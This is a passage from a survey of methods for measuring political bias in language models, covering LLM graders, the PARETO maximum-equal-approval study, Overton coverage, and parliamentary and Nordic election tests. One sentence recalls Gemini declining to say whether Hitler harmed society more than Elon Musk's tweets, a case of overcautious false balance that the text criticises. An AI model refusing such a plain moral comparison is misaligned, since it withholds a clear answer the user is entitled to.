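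The graders disagreed in the same way in the *Clash of Languages* comparison. In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the help for the pro side as better, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the two sides as treated equally. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model had listed the arguments that the user wanted and then rebutted each one. The grading instructions probably contribute to the disagreement, because they include quality as a criterion but the three options describe only whether the model helped or declined. A separate score for quality would remove the ambiguity.

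Graders can also agree and all be wrong. The three graders in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. They distinguished the two sides, giving a clearly left-wing test answer an average of +50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3. But all three placed a balanced one left of centre, and adding more graders with the same error would not have revealed it.

Graders can also agree on a comparison but differ widely in strictness. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* had four models rate the encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, but all four models found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Removing the definition of neutrality from the instructions left 86% of the ratings unchanged, so in this case the choice of grader mattered more than the wording of the rubric. A score such as "90% neutral" therefore means little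 without the grader's name. Comparisons between models are safer if several graders agree on them.

### Grading competitors and using different system prompts

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, published by the evaluation group Forum AI, compares this to a company auditing its own accounts. A grader may give higher scores to answers written in its own style. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this by comparing each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the other two graders' verdicts on them. Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other graders did. The gap was under half a point for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, so the risk of self-preference varies between graders.

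Anthropic's results don't suggest strong favouritism, since Claude graded Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Grok likewise rated Grokipedia, which it wrote, less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin of the four graders. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with another grader.

Anthropic chose the definition, trained Claude towards it and then tested Claude on it, and changing the grader doesn't remove that advantage. Claude was also instructed, in its system prompt, to follow the even-handed behaviour that the test rewards, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The prompt could explain much of the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but not the whole ranking, because Gemini came first without one. A fair comparison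 would run every model once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its consumer app.

### A high paired score and a biased default answer

Paired requests mostly test whether a model helps both sides, and they reveal little about what it says when the user hasn't taken a side. A model can write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax and still recommend the tax whenever a user asks a neutral question. OpenAI's test covers that case better because a fifth of its questions are neutral.

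Paired scores have also become too high to separate good models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to their predecessors' scores. It adds that three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, are reviewing how the models handle political conversations.

Opus 4.7 did less well on a different test a few weeks later. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Almost half of the prompts came from forums and social media, and all four models could search the web. One grader judged whether each answer was neutral, and a second determined the direction of any lean in the answers that failed.

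| Model (May 2026) | Answers judged neutral | Direction of failures with a clear lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

Opus 4.7's scores of 95% and 82.2% could both be accurate, because the two tests measure different things under different conditions. The 12.7-to-1 ratio gives information that an even-handedness percentage can't, but it should be interpreted carefully because it leaves out failures with no clear lean and depends on how evenly the prompts provoke left-wing and right-wing mistakes.

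### Sorting requests by type and learning from experts

The NewsBench graders use a method that Forum AI describes more fully in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. It starts from the premise that nobody can judge whether an answer is neutral without knowing the request.

The grader therefore sorts each request into a type, such as factual, directed (asking for one side), loaded, normative (asking what should be done) or open-ended. It then follows a flowchart with rules for that type and gives a verdict of neutral or not neutral. The carbon tax can illustrate how this works:

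| Request | Type | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| How does a carbon tax work? | Factual | Adding that the tax is overdue |
| Write a speech against a carbon tax | Directed | Refusing, or arguing for the tax |
| Why do greens want to bankrupt drivers? | Loaded | Accepting the premise, or lecturing the user |
| Should we have a carbon tax? | Normative | Steering the user towards one answer |
| What is the debate about carbon taxes? | Open-ended | Calling the issue "nuanced" and then presenting one side |

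Work on the grader began with interviews in which senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals explained how they judged real model answers. Forum AI turned their reasoning into written rules with examples of passes and failures. Other experts used the rules to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team then adjusted the grader to match these labels as closely as possible, without changing the rules to suit the grader.

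The final check used about 160 answers not used in the adjustments. Two experts agreed on neutrality with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader's F1 against the final expert labels was 0.86. Judging the direction of a lean was harder, with an alpha of 0.65 between experts and an F1 of 0.79 for the grader.

This is better evidence than agreement between models, because it compares the grader with informed people who used the same rules. Their labels can still be wrong, and another panel might have written different rules. Experts agreed even less about whether individual factual claims were supported, with an alpha of 0.39. A senior reviewer examined more than 200 cases where the grader had labeled a claim false and the experts had labeled it true, and found the grader's label correct or reasonable in 60% of them.

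Forum AI also claims that a capable model can't replace expert guidance, based on a comparison in which two coding agents wrote their own rubrics without seeing expert labels. When identifying bad sources, the agents reached kappas of 0.03 and 0.30 with the experts, while the calibrated grader reached 0.79. The comparison covered only the quality of cited sources, not neutrality. The experts had also decided what counted as a bad source, so a system that never saw their definition was bound to do worse. A fairer test would give an uncalibrated model the written rules and measure how much calibration adds.

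Forum AI keeps its full flowcharts and test prompts private to stop companies from training on the test, so outsiders can't check its rules the way they can check Anthropic's. The graders also run on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged neutrality in NewsBench, where Opus 4.7 was one of the models tested.

### Validating a grader

A designer should begin with human labels for several hundred answers. The sample should include answers from every model under test, answers to requests from both political sides, and enough biased answers to measure how often the grader misses them. At least two people should label each answer without seeing the grader's score or the model's name. If they often disagree, the designer should revise the rubric before evaluating the grader. With 160 answers, an agreement rate of 86% has a margin of error of about five points.

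The labels give two numbers. The hit rate is the share of biased answers that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fair answers that it flags by mistake. They allow a correction to the raw result:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction can be large. The NewsBench neutrality grader's average recall over the two verdicts was 0.85. If its hit rate is 85% and its false-alarm rate is 15%, the 17.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers that it flagged correspond to a true rate of (0.178 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or 4%, and Grok 4.3's flagged rate of 29.9% becomes 21%. The order of the models stays the same, but most of Claude's apparent failures would be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were instead 7%, which a sample of this size can't rule out, Claude's true rate would be about 14%. Published pass rates should therefore come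 with both of the grader's error rates.

Next, the designer should have the grader score answers whose lean is known and use the balanced answers' score as the reference point.

The designer should then swap the two political sides to test whether the grader treats them alike. For paired requests, the simplest swap shows the grader the same two answers in the opposite order, so a verdict of A should become B. This detects a preference for whichever answer comes first. Detecting a political preference requires mirrored answers. If the original pair has a strong essay for the carbon tax and a weak one against it, the mirrored pair has a weak essay for it and a strong one against it. Swapping only the party names isn't enough, because the arguments still reveal the side and some sentences become false. People from both sides should check that the mirrored essays match the originals in quality.

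Suppose a grader compares 100 original pairs and marks the left as better helped in 20 and the right in 5, for a net score of +15. If the grader were unbiased, its net score on the mirrored pairs would be −15. Instead, it marks the left as better helped in 8 and the right in 15, for a net score of −7. If c is the answers' lean and g is the grader's, then c + g = 15 and −c + g = −7. So g = 4 and c = 11, and about a quarter of the apparent lean comes from the grader.

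*Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in international conflicts, comes close to this approach. Its grader was Claude, whose developer had no model in the test. Claude had to support each score with quotations from both answers and name the country that any inconsistency favoured. The researchers repeated the grading with a model from another developer, hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed, and had two people assess 50 pairs of answers without seeing the grades. Hiding the names made little difference, and the two model graders ranked the tested models consistently.

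Hiding names works less well for domestic politics, since an essay against abortion reveals its side without mentioning a party. Mirrored answers take more work, but 100 pairs are enough to detect a large preference, and the designer can reuse them. The designer should repeat all the checks whenever the grader's developer updates the model, because an updated grader may apply the same rubric more strictly.

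## Having people on opposing sides judge the answers

Model graders apply rules written by a company or a panel of experts, and those rules may miss things the public objects to. A more direct method is to show the answers to people on opposing sides of the issue. Researchers have asked such people which way an answer leans, whether they approve of it, and whether it represents their view.

### Asking which way an answer leans

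In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested 24 models from eight companies on 30 contested topics, such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers with one another, giving 180,126 assessments, about 18 each. Respondents judged whether an answer was slanted and towards which party, and the researchers averaged these judgements for each model.

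Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so Republican suspicion can't fully explain the result. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which respondents rated closest to neutral.

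In one example of what people were reacting to, a model from Alibaba called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the states remain divided. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a cautious tone, which a model can adopt while still giving one side the better arguments.

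In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a rerun from late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted.

An average slant score can hide disagreement. If half the respondents think an answer favours Democrats and half think it favours Republicans, the average is zero, the same as when everyone finds it neutral. Slant is also a poor guide to an answer's quality, since a refusal can score zero.

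### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring approval separately on each side of an issue. For a request x and an answer y, s₁(x, y) is the average approval from the first side and s₂(x, y) is the average approval from the second, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The frontier, written P(x), therefore leaves out every answer that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

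y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They call this point maximum equal approval. Suppose a user asks whether to keep the death penalty, and a researcher compares four answers. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Approval from opponents of the death penalty | Approval from supporters | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for abolition | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
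| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Lists which states have it, with no arguments | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No |
| Argues for keeping it | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 | Yes |

The list of states has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives the best case for each. That answer has the smallest gap of the three on the frontier, so it is the neutral answer. Without the frontier requirement, the rule would reward answers that both sides find equally useless.

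If a model could produce every possible answer, the frontier would normally include one with exactly equal approval from both sides. Real studies test only a few answers, so the formula for the gap can matter. Suppose the frontier has only two answers, and approval from the two sides is 0.80 and 0.66 for the first and 0.60 and 0.70 for the second. The second has the smaller gap (0.10 against 0.14), but the first has the higher minimum (0.66 against 0.60). Stray and colleagues tried the difference, the ratio and the minimum, and their main results hardly changed.

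### How the PARETO study worked

The team applied this definition to 20 US policy issues. For each issue, they searched past polls for a question that captured the main disagreement, and they used participants' answers to assign them to a side. They also took ten requests per issue from Reddit and edited them lightly. There were two requests for each of five slants, ranging from strongly for to strongly against.

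Each of the 200 requests received eight answers of about 150 words each. Five were default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one that condensed those two arguments into paragraphs of equal length. The balanced answer ended with the trade-offs and took no side. The team removed bold type and headings from all 1,600 answers so that formatting would not affect the ratings.

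The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The statements correlated strongly, so the team based its main results on the approval ratings.

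About 19 people read each answer, which is too few to estimate approval on both sides. The results therefore average over the ten requests on an issue, giving about 186 readers for each kind of answer. They show which kind of answer people on both sides approve of, but not which answer to a particular request is best.

### What participants approved of

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both sides.

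The table gives averages over the 20 issues. The gap on a typical issue is the average difference between the two scores, regardless of which is higher. It can be calculated from the two average scores and the average of the lower score on each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap on a typical issue | On the frontier | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
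| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 65% of issues | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 85% | 60% |

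Grok's averages for the two sides were almost equal, but only because its leans on different issues cancelled out. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On a typical issue, the gap between the two sides was as large for Grok as for Gemini. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, another answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one.

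GPT's default answers, by contrast, were often on the frontier, but at a point that liberals liked more. Four of the five default models leaned liberal on average, in line with the slant study, though on vouchers and hate speech most of them got more approval from conservatives.

The balanced answers may be as even as this study could detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.3 and the sides are equal in size, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.03 to 0.04 per issue. The near-equal scores for balanced answers also suggest that conservatives did not mark every answer down out of distrust of AI. Comparing the balanced answers with the default ones is somewhat unfair, because only the balanced answers came from instructions to cover both sides.

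On average, each side's approval was about 0.06 points lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on two issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute this to participants who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But GPT wrote both sides' paragraphs, and paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, which could also explain the drop. Having campaigners on each side write their own paragraph would separate the two explanations.

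Participants rated an answer that argued only their own case about as fair as a balanced one, with a difference of at most 2%. People may not notice a slant they agree with, which may explain why respondents in the slant study seemed to prefer unslanted answers, while participants in PARETO preferred answers on their own side. If a designer asks only whether an answer is fair and doesn't split the results by the raters' side, the ratings will partly measure how many raters agree with the answer.

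### Counting the views an answer represents

An answer can please two sides and still leave out smaller groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed that a model could instead present every reasonable answer in the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as open to discussion. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a score.

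They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each one three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. A program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, and its coverage is

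number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

The program found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the demand for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of 0.66. PARETO used the same question but divided people into two sides. Six groups capture more of the disagreement than two, but with about 60 participants per question, roughly three people held the mixed position.

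The models' scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.42. Together, the eight models' answers covered only 69% of the viewpoints. A hypothetical model that represented just the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

The cut-off probably explains part of this. Suppose an answer gives each of three groups' views a paragraph, and every group rates it 3.8. Those ratings fall below the cut-off, so the answer's coverage is zero. An answer that argues one group's case and gets ratings of 4.8, 1.5 and 1.5 has a coverage of 1/3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this tendency to favour one-sided answers, and its team changed the scoring instructions to reduce it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cut-offs down to 3.6 and call the rankings robust, but the median rank correlation with the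 original ranking was 0.64, so about five of the 28 pairs of models changed places.

Coverage also doesn't penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold. If people hold six views, and an answer presents four of them plus four that nobody holds, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/8.

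Approval and coverage don't always rise together. Adding a paragraph for a small group may raise coverage but make the answer longer and annoy everyone else, and only approval reflects that annoyance. Approval from two large sides can stay high even when the answer leaves out the small group's views. Coverage can also depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compares answers with the claims people make in online discussions, found that models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals a belief.

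Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that coverage may trade off against perceived neutrality, because models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (r = −0.41). The trade-off remains a guess, because with only seven models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.89 to +0.50.

### Approval and truth

The most serious objection to human judgement is that people may approve of false statements. Among the invented replies about a carbon tax, the one that wrongly described scientists as divided about global warming would rank highest under maximum equal approval, because both sides approved of it equally.

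Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies depend at least partly on values. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, and they cite research in which political motives helped volunteers check facts. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether this works for maximum equal approval. Participants in PARETO read 150 words with few sources, so they could probably catch a crude distortion but not a plausible invented statistic. Neither side would be inclined to challenge a false claim that flatters both.

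A designer can test whether raters' approval depends on accuracy by giving half of them a balanced answer and the other half the same answer with one false claim added. If approval is no lower in the second group, it can't serve as a check on facts, and the designer needs a separate accuracy test to remove false answers before the rating starts.

Hall accepts that perceived slant has the same weakness. He told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions, and that neutral answers could favour the status quo. In Free Systems he recalls that Google's Gemini once declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets. He wants developers to document when a model defaults to neutrality and when it states a conclusion.

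Another objection is that treating both sides equally ignores differences in power. Stray and colleagues give three replies. Equal weight already helps a minority, because its approval counts as much as the majority's. Favouring one side would drive the other side to different sources. And people often disagree about which side has the power. But they accept that some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, should get no hearing.

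### Who the raters are and how many sides there are

All three studies used American participants, so their results apply to American disputes. PARETO and OvertonScore recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Its users may be more comfortable with technology than other people who share their politics. PARETO aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and had to raise the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Participants were mostly women, with an average age of 40. Age, sex and ethnicity had little effect on approval within this sample, but people who never join such panels might react differently.

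Dividing people by issue instead of party fits the data better. Most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left–right division. Splitting the sample into Democrats and Republicans would have put supporters and opponents of the policy in both groups.

Two sides can still be too few, because people on the same side may disagree. PARETO grouped people who want abortion legal in all cases with those who want it legal in most, so an answer that the first group loves and the second dislikes could have the same average approval as one that both find acceptable. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides from survey data with a method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently large group with similar views. With 1,000 people and four positions, for example,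 a like-minded group of 250 would get its own position. The definition of the frontier works for any number of sides, but each additional side requires more raters.

### Repeating the ratings for new models

Developers release models faster than researchers publish studies, and newer versions have already replaced most of those in PARETO. Hall considers large surveys too expensive to run regularly, but adding a model costs less than the original study if the issues and requests stay the same. PARETO's participants earned between $17,000 and $22,000 in total. Rating one more model at the same level of detail would take about 930 participants and cost between $2,100 and $2,800, plus the platform's fees. The new group should also rate some of the old balanced answers, so that a change in the raters doesn't look like a change in the model.

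That would measure the overall gap between the sides to within about 0.02 points, but the gap on a single issue only to within about 0.09. Reducing the margin on each issue to 0.05 would take roughly 280 raters per side. These figures again assume a standard deviation of 0.3.

A language model that predicts people's ratings would be cheaper still. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then had it predict the participant's rating of one more answer. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

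They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from predicted and human ratings. But they replaced one model's ratings at a time with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in the predictions and seventh in the human ratings. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. Gemini's errors also differed slightly by political party.

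*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) warns that a high overall correlation can hide systematic disagreement with people, and recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. When a simulator estimates approval, its errors need to be checked separately for each side. A simulator that overestimates liberal approval by 0.05 and underestimates conservative approval by 0.05 has an average error of zero, but it creates a gap of 0.10, almost as large as GPT's.

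Stray and colleagues propose using their data to validate simulated participants. Simulating these participants would be harder than predicting representation ratings, because each person in PARETO rated only one answer per issue. A simulator would have to work from the person's position and ratings on other issues. Simulated raters are probably good enough to discard weak drafts during development, the use Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest. For a published score, people on each side should still rate the final answers.

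## Comparing models with parties across countries and languages

A left–right scale built for American disputes works poorly in other countries. Tax-funded healthcare for everyone is a left-wing demand in the US, but Swedish parties across the spectrum support it. Policy towards North Korea divides South Korean parties and has no real American equivalent. Parties also combine positions differently. The centre-left Social Democrats take the same position as the nationalist Sweden Democrats on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, while the Centre Party sides with the Left Party. A grader that treated support for a third gender as left-wing would place the Social Democrats on the right.

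Local parties are a better reference point, because their votes in parliament and their answers to election questionnaires are on record.

### Having models vote on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected motions from three parliaments. A motion is a formal proposal that asks the government to act or states a view.

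| Parliament | Motions | Years | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers kept only the part of each motion that calls for action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. The models had to answer "for" or "against", except on the Spanish motions, where they could also abstain. Eight were general-purpose models, all now old and most of them small, such as GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers also tested NorskGPT, built for Norwegian, on the Norwegian motions and Aguila, built for Spanish, on the Spanish ones.

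In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with right-wing ones, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Rewording the instruction in the Dutch and Norwegian tests changed some votes, mainly in the smaller models, but not this overall pattern.

Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same two scales, taken from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One scale runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's two ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the others, the formula explained 81–97% of the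 variation in the ratings.

On the Dutch map, the models scored roughly 4–6 on the economic scale and 5–6 on the cultural one, close to the middle of both, while the progressive Dutch parties score about 1–2 on the cultural scale. This doesn't support Chen and colleagues' description of the models as liberal and progressive in all three countries. The models' middle position may also be partly noise, since a model that voted at random would probably land near the middle too. The check on left-out parties can't rule this out, because it shows only that the formula works for parties, and a model may combine votes in ways that no party does.

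A model's tendency to agree with motions can also distort its agreement scores. Suppose a left-wing opposition party votes for 75 of 100 motions and a right-wing governing party votes for 35. A model that always answers "for" agrees with the left-wing party 75% of the time and the right-wing party 35% of the time, without any political preference. Studies using this method should also publish the scores that imaginary models would get by always voting for or always voting against.

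### Remembered votes and missing strategy

Parliaments publish their votes, so a model's training data may include the result of a motion. The same problem could have affected Barmettler's test on Swiss referenda, in which GPT-5.4's votes matched the public's in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got 55% or less. Guessing at random would match at least 12 of 13 about once in 600 attempts. GPT-5.4 may be good at predicting how the Swiss vote, but it may also have memorized the results. Using only motions from after a model's training data ends would remove this doubt.

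Parties also vote for reasons that don't appear in a motion. A governing party may reject a proposal it likes because a coalition partner objects or a minister has already promised to act. An opposition party can support an expensive proposal knowing that it will fail. A model given only the motion lacks this context, so it would often vote differently from a party even if it fully shared the party's values.

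Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating a political preference by adding a party's name to the instruction and leaving the motion unchanged. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no party named and 45 when the instruction attributes them to Vox, the effect is −15 percentage points. GPT-4o mini became clearly less supportive in all three countries when the instruction named a right-wing party. Positive effects were weaker and less consistent. A party's name can legitimately change a vote, though, because it helps clarify a vague text. A motion to "review asylum procedures" probably means stricter rules if the PVV proposed it.

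### Written texts before the Swedish election

Voting for or against is still a forced choice. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* instead examined what six models wrote in Swedish in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study used 97 proposals from three Swedish voting advice tools, which also list the positions of all eight parties in parliament, and added ten of its own. Combining these 107 issues with three framings and 77 writing tasks translated from IssueBench gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

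Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts, using the same labels as IssueBench. The team converted these to a scale from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). On the third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely for it, one mostly for it, 25 balanced ones, 17 mostly against it and 20 entirely against it, and refused three times. Its score is

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

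The tools record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. Grok is therefore 2.46 away from the Left Party (+2), 1.54 from the Social Democrats (−2) and 0.54 from the Liberals (−1). The table gives the average distance over the 97 issues for five of the eight parties, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
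| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology presents these results as evidence that most of the models stay in the middle.

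The distances are weak evidence for that because, like IssueBench's net stance score, they make a cautious model look closer to parties with milder positions. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 away from a party that "agrees" with a proposal and 2 away from a party that "completely agrees". GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances probably depend more on how firmly each party answered than on GPT's politics.

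The "neutral" framing also encourages agreement, as in the paper's example, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly negative texts on any issue under this framing, even though the issues included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed.

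Comparisons between models are more trustworthy, since every model received the same prompts.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |

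Grok was further in the conservative direction on all four proposals, whether that meant supporting the proposal or opposing it, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the pattern. The evidence that Grok differs from the others is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the others are centrist. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links the difference to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to match his own views, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The grading also needs confirmation, because the two people labelling 540 texts to check it had not yet finished.

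### Candidate tests in Denmark

Danish candidates answer questionnaires before an election to help voters choose between them. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, take positions on statements from these questionnaires. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that all the models were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

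The team also created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The favoured parties come from the far left, the centre and the free-market right, so a simple left lean can't explain the pattern. The models may have better information about some parties than others, or be better at distinguishing their positions. Comparing each recommendation with the party of the candidate who supplied the answers would show which voters the chatbots match with the wrong party.

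Both Nordic studies found the models close to the Social Democrats, although the universities' headlines sound opposed, with the Danish one calling chatbots biased and the Swedish one placing most of them in the middle. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the task. Suppose a model "agrees" with a wealth tax every time a candidate test makes it choose, which gives a score of +1. Suppose also that, given 77 writing tasks about the tax, the same model produces 60 balanced texts, 12 mostly for it and five mostly against it, which gives (12 − 5)/77, or +0.09. The candidate test measures which side the model picks when it has to choose, while the writing tasks measure how often a user would receive a slanted text.

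The gap can also be reversed, because a request for a manifesto practically requires a one-sided text. The two studies used different countries, models and scoring, so comparing them can't show how much the format matters. Measuring that would require testing the same models on the same statements in both formats.

### Language and the developer's country

A Swedish result may differ from an American one because of the language of the prompts, the country the issues concern or the company that built the model. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, varied all three in one experiment. They grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 30 issues about each country. They combined these 60 issues with 100 of IssueBench's writing tasks, three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts, which they gave to each of two American and two Chinese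 models.

The table is calculated from their results. It shows the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
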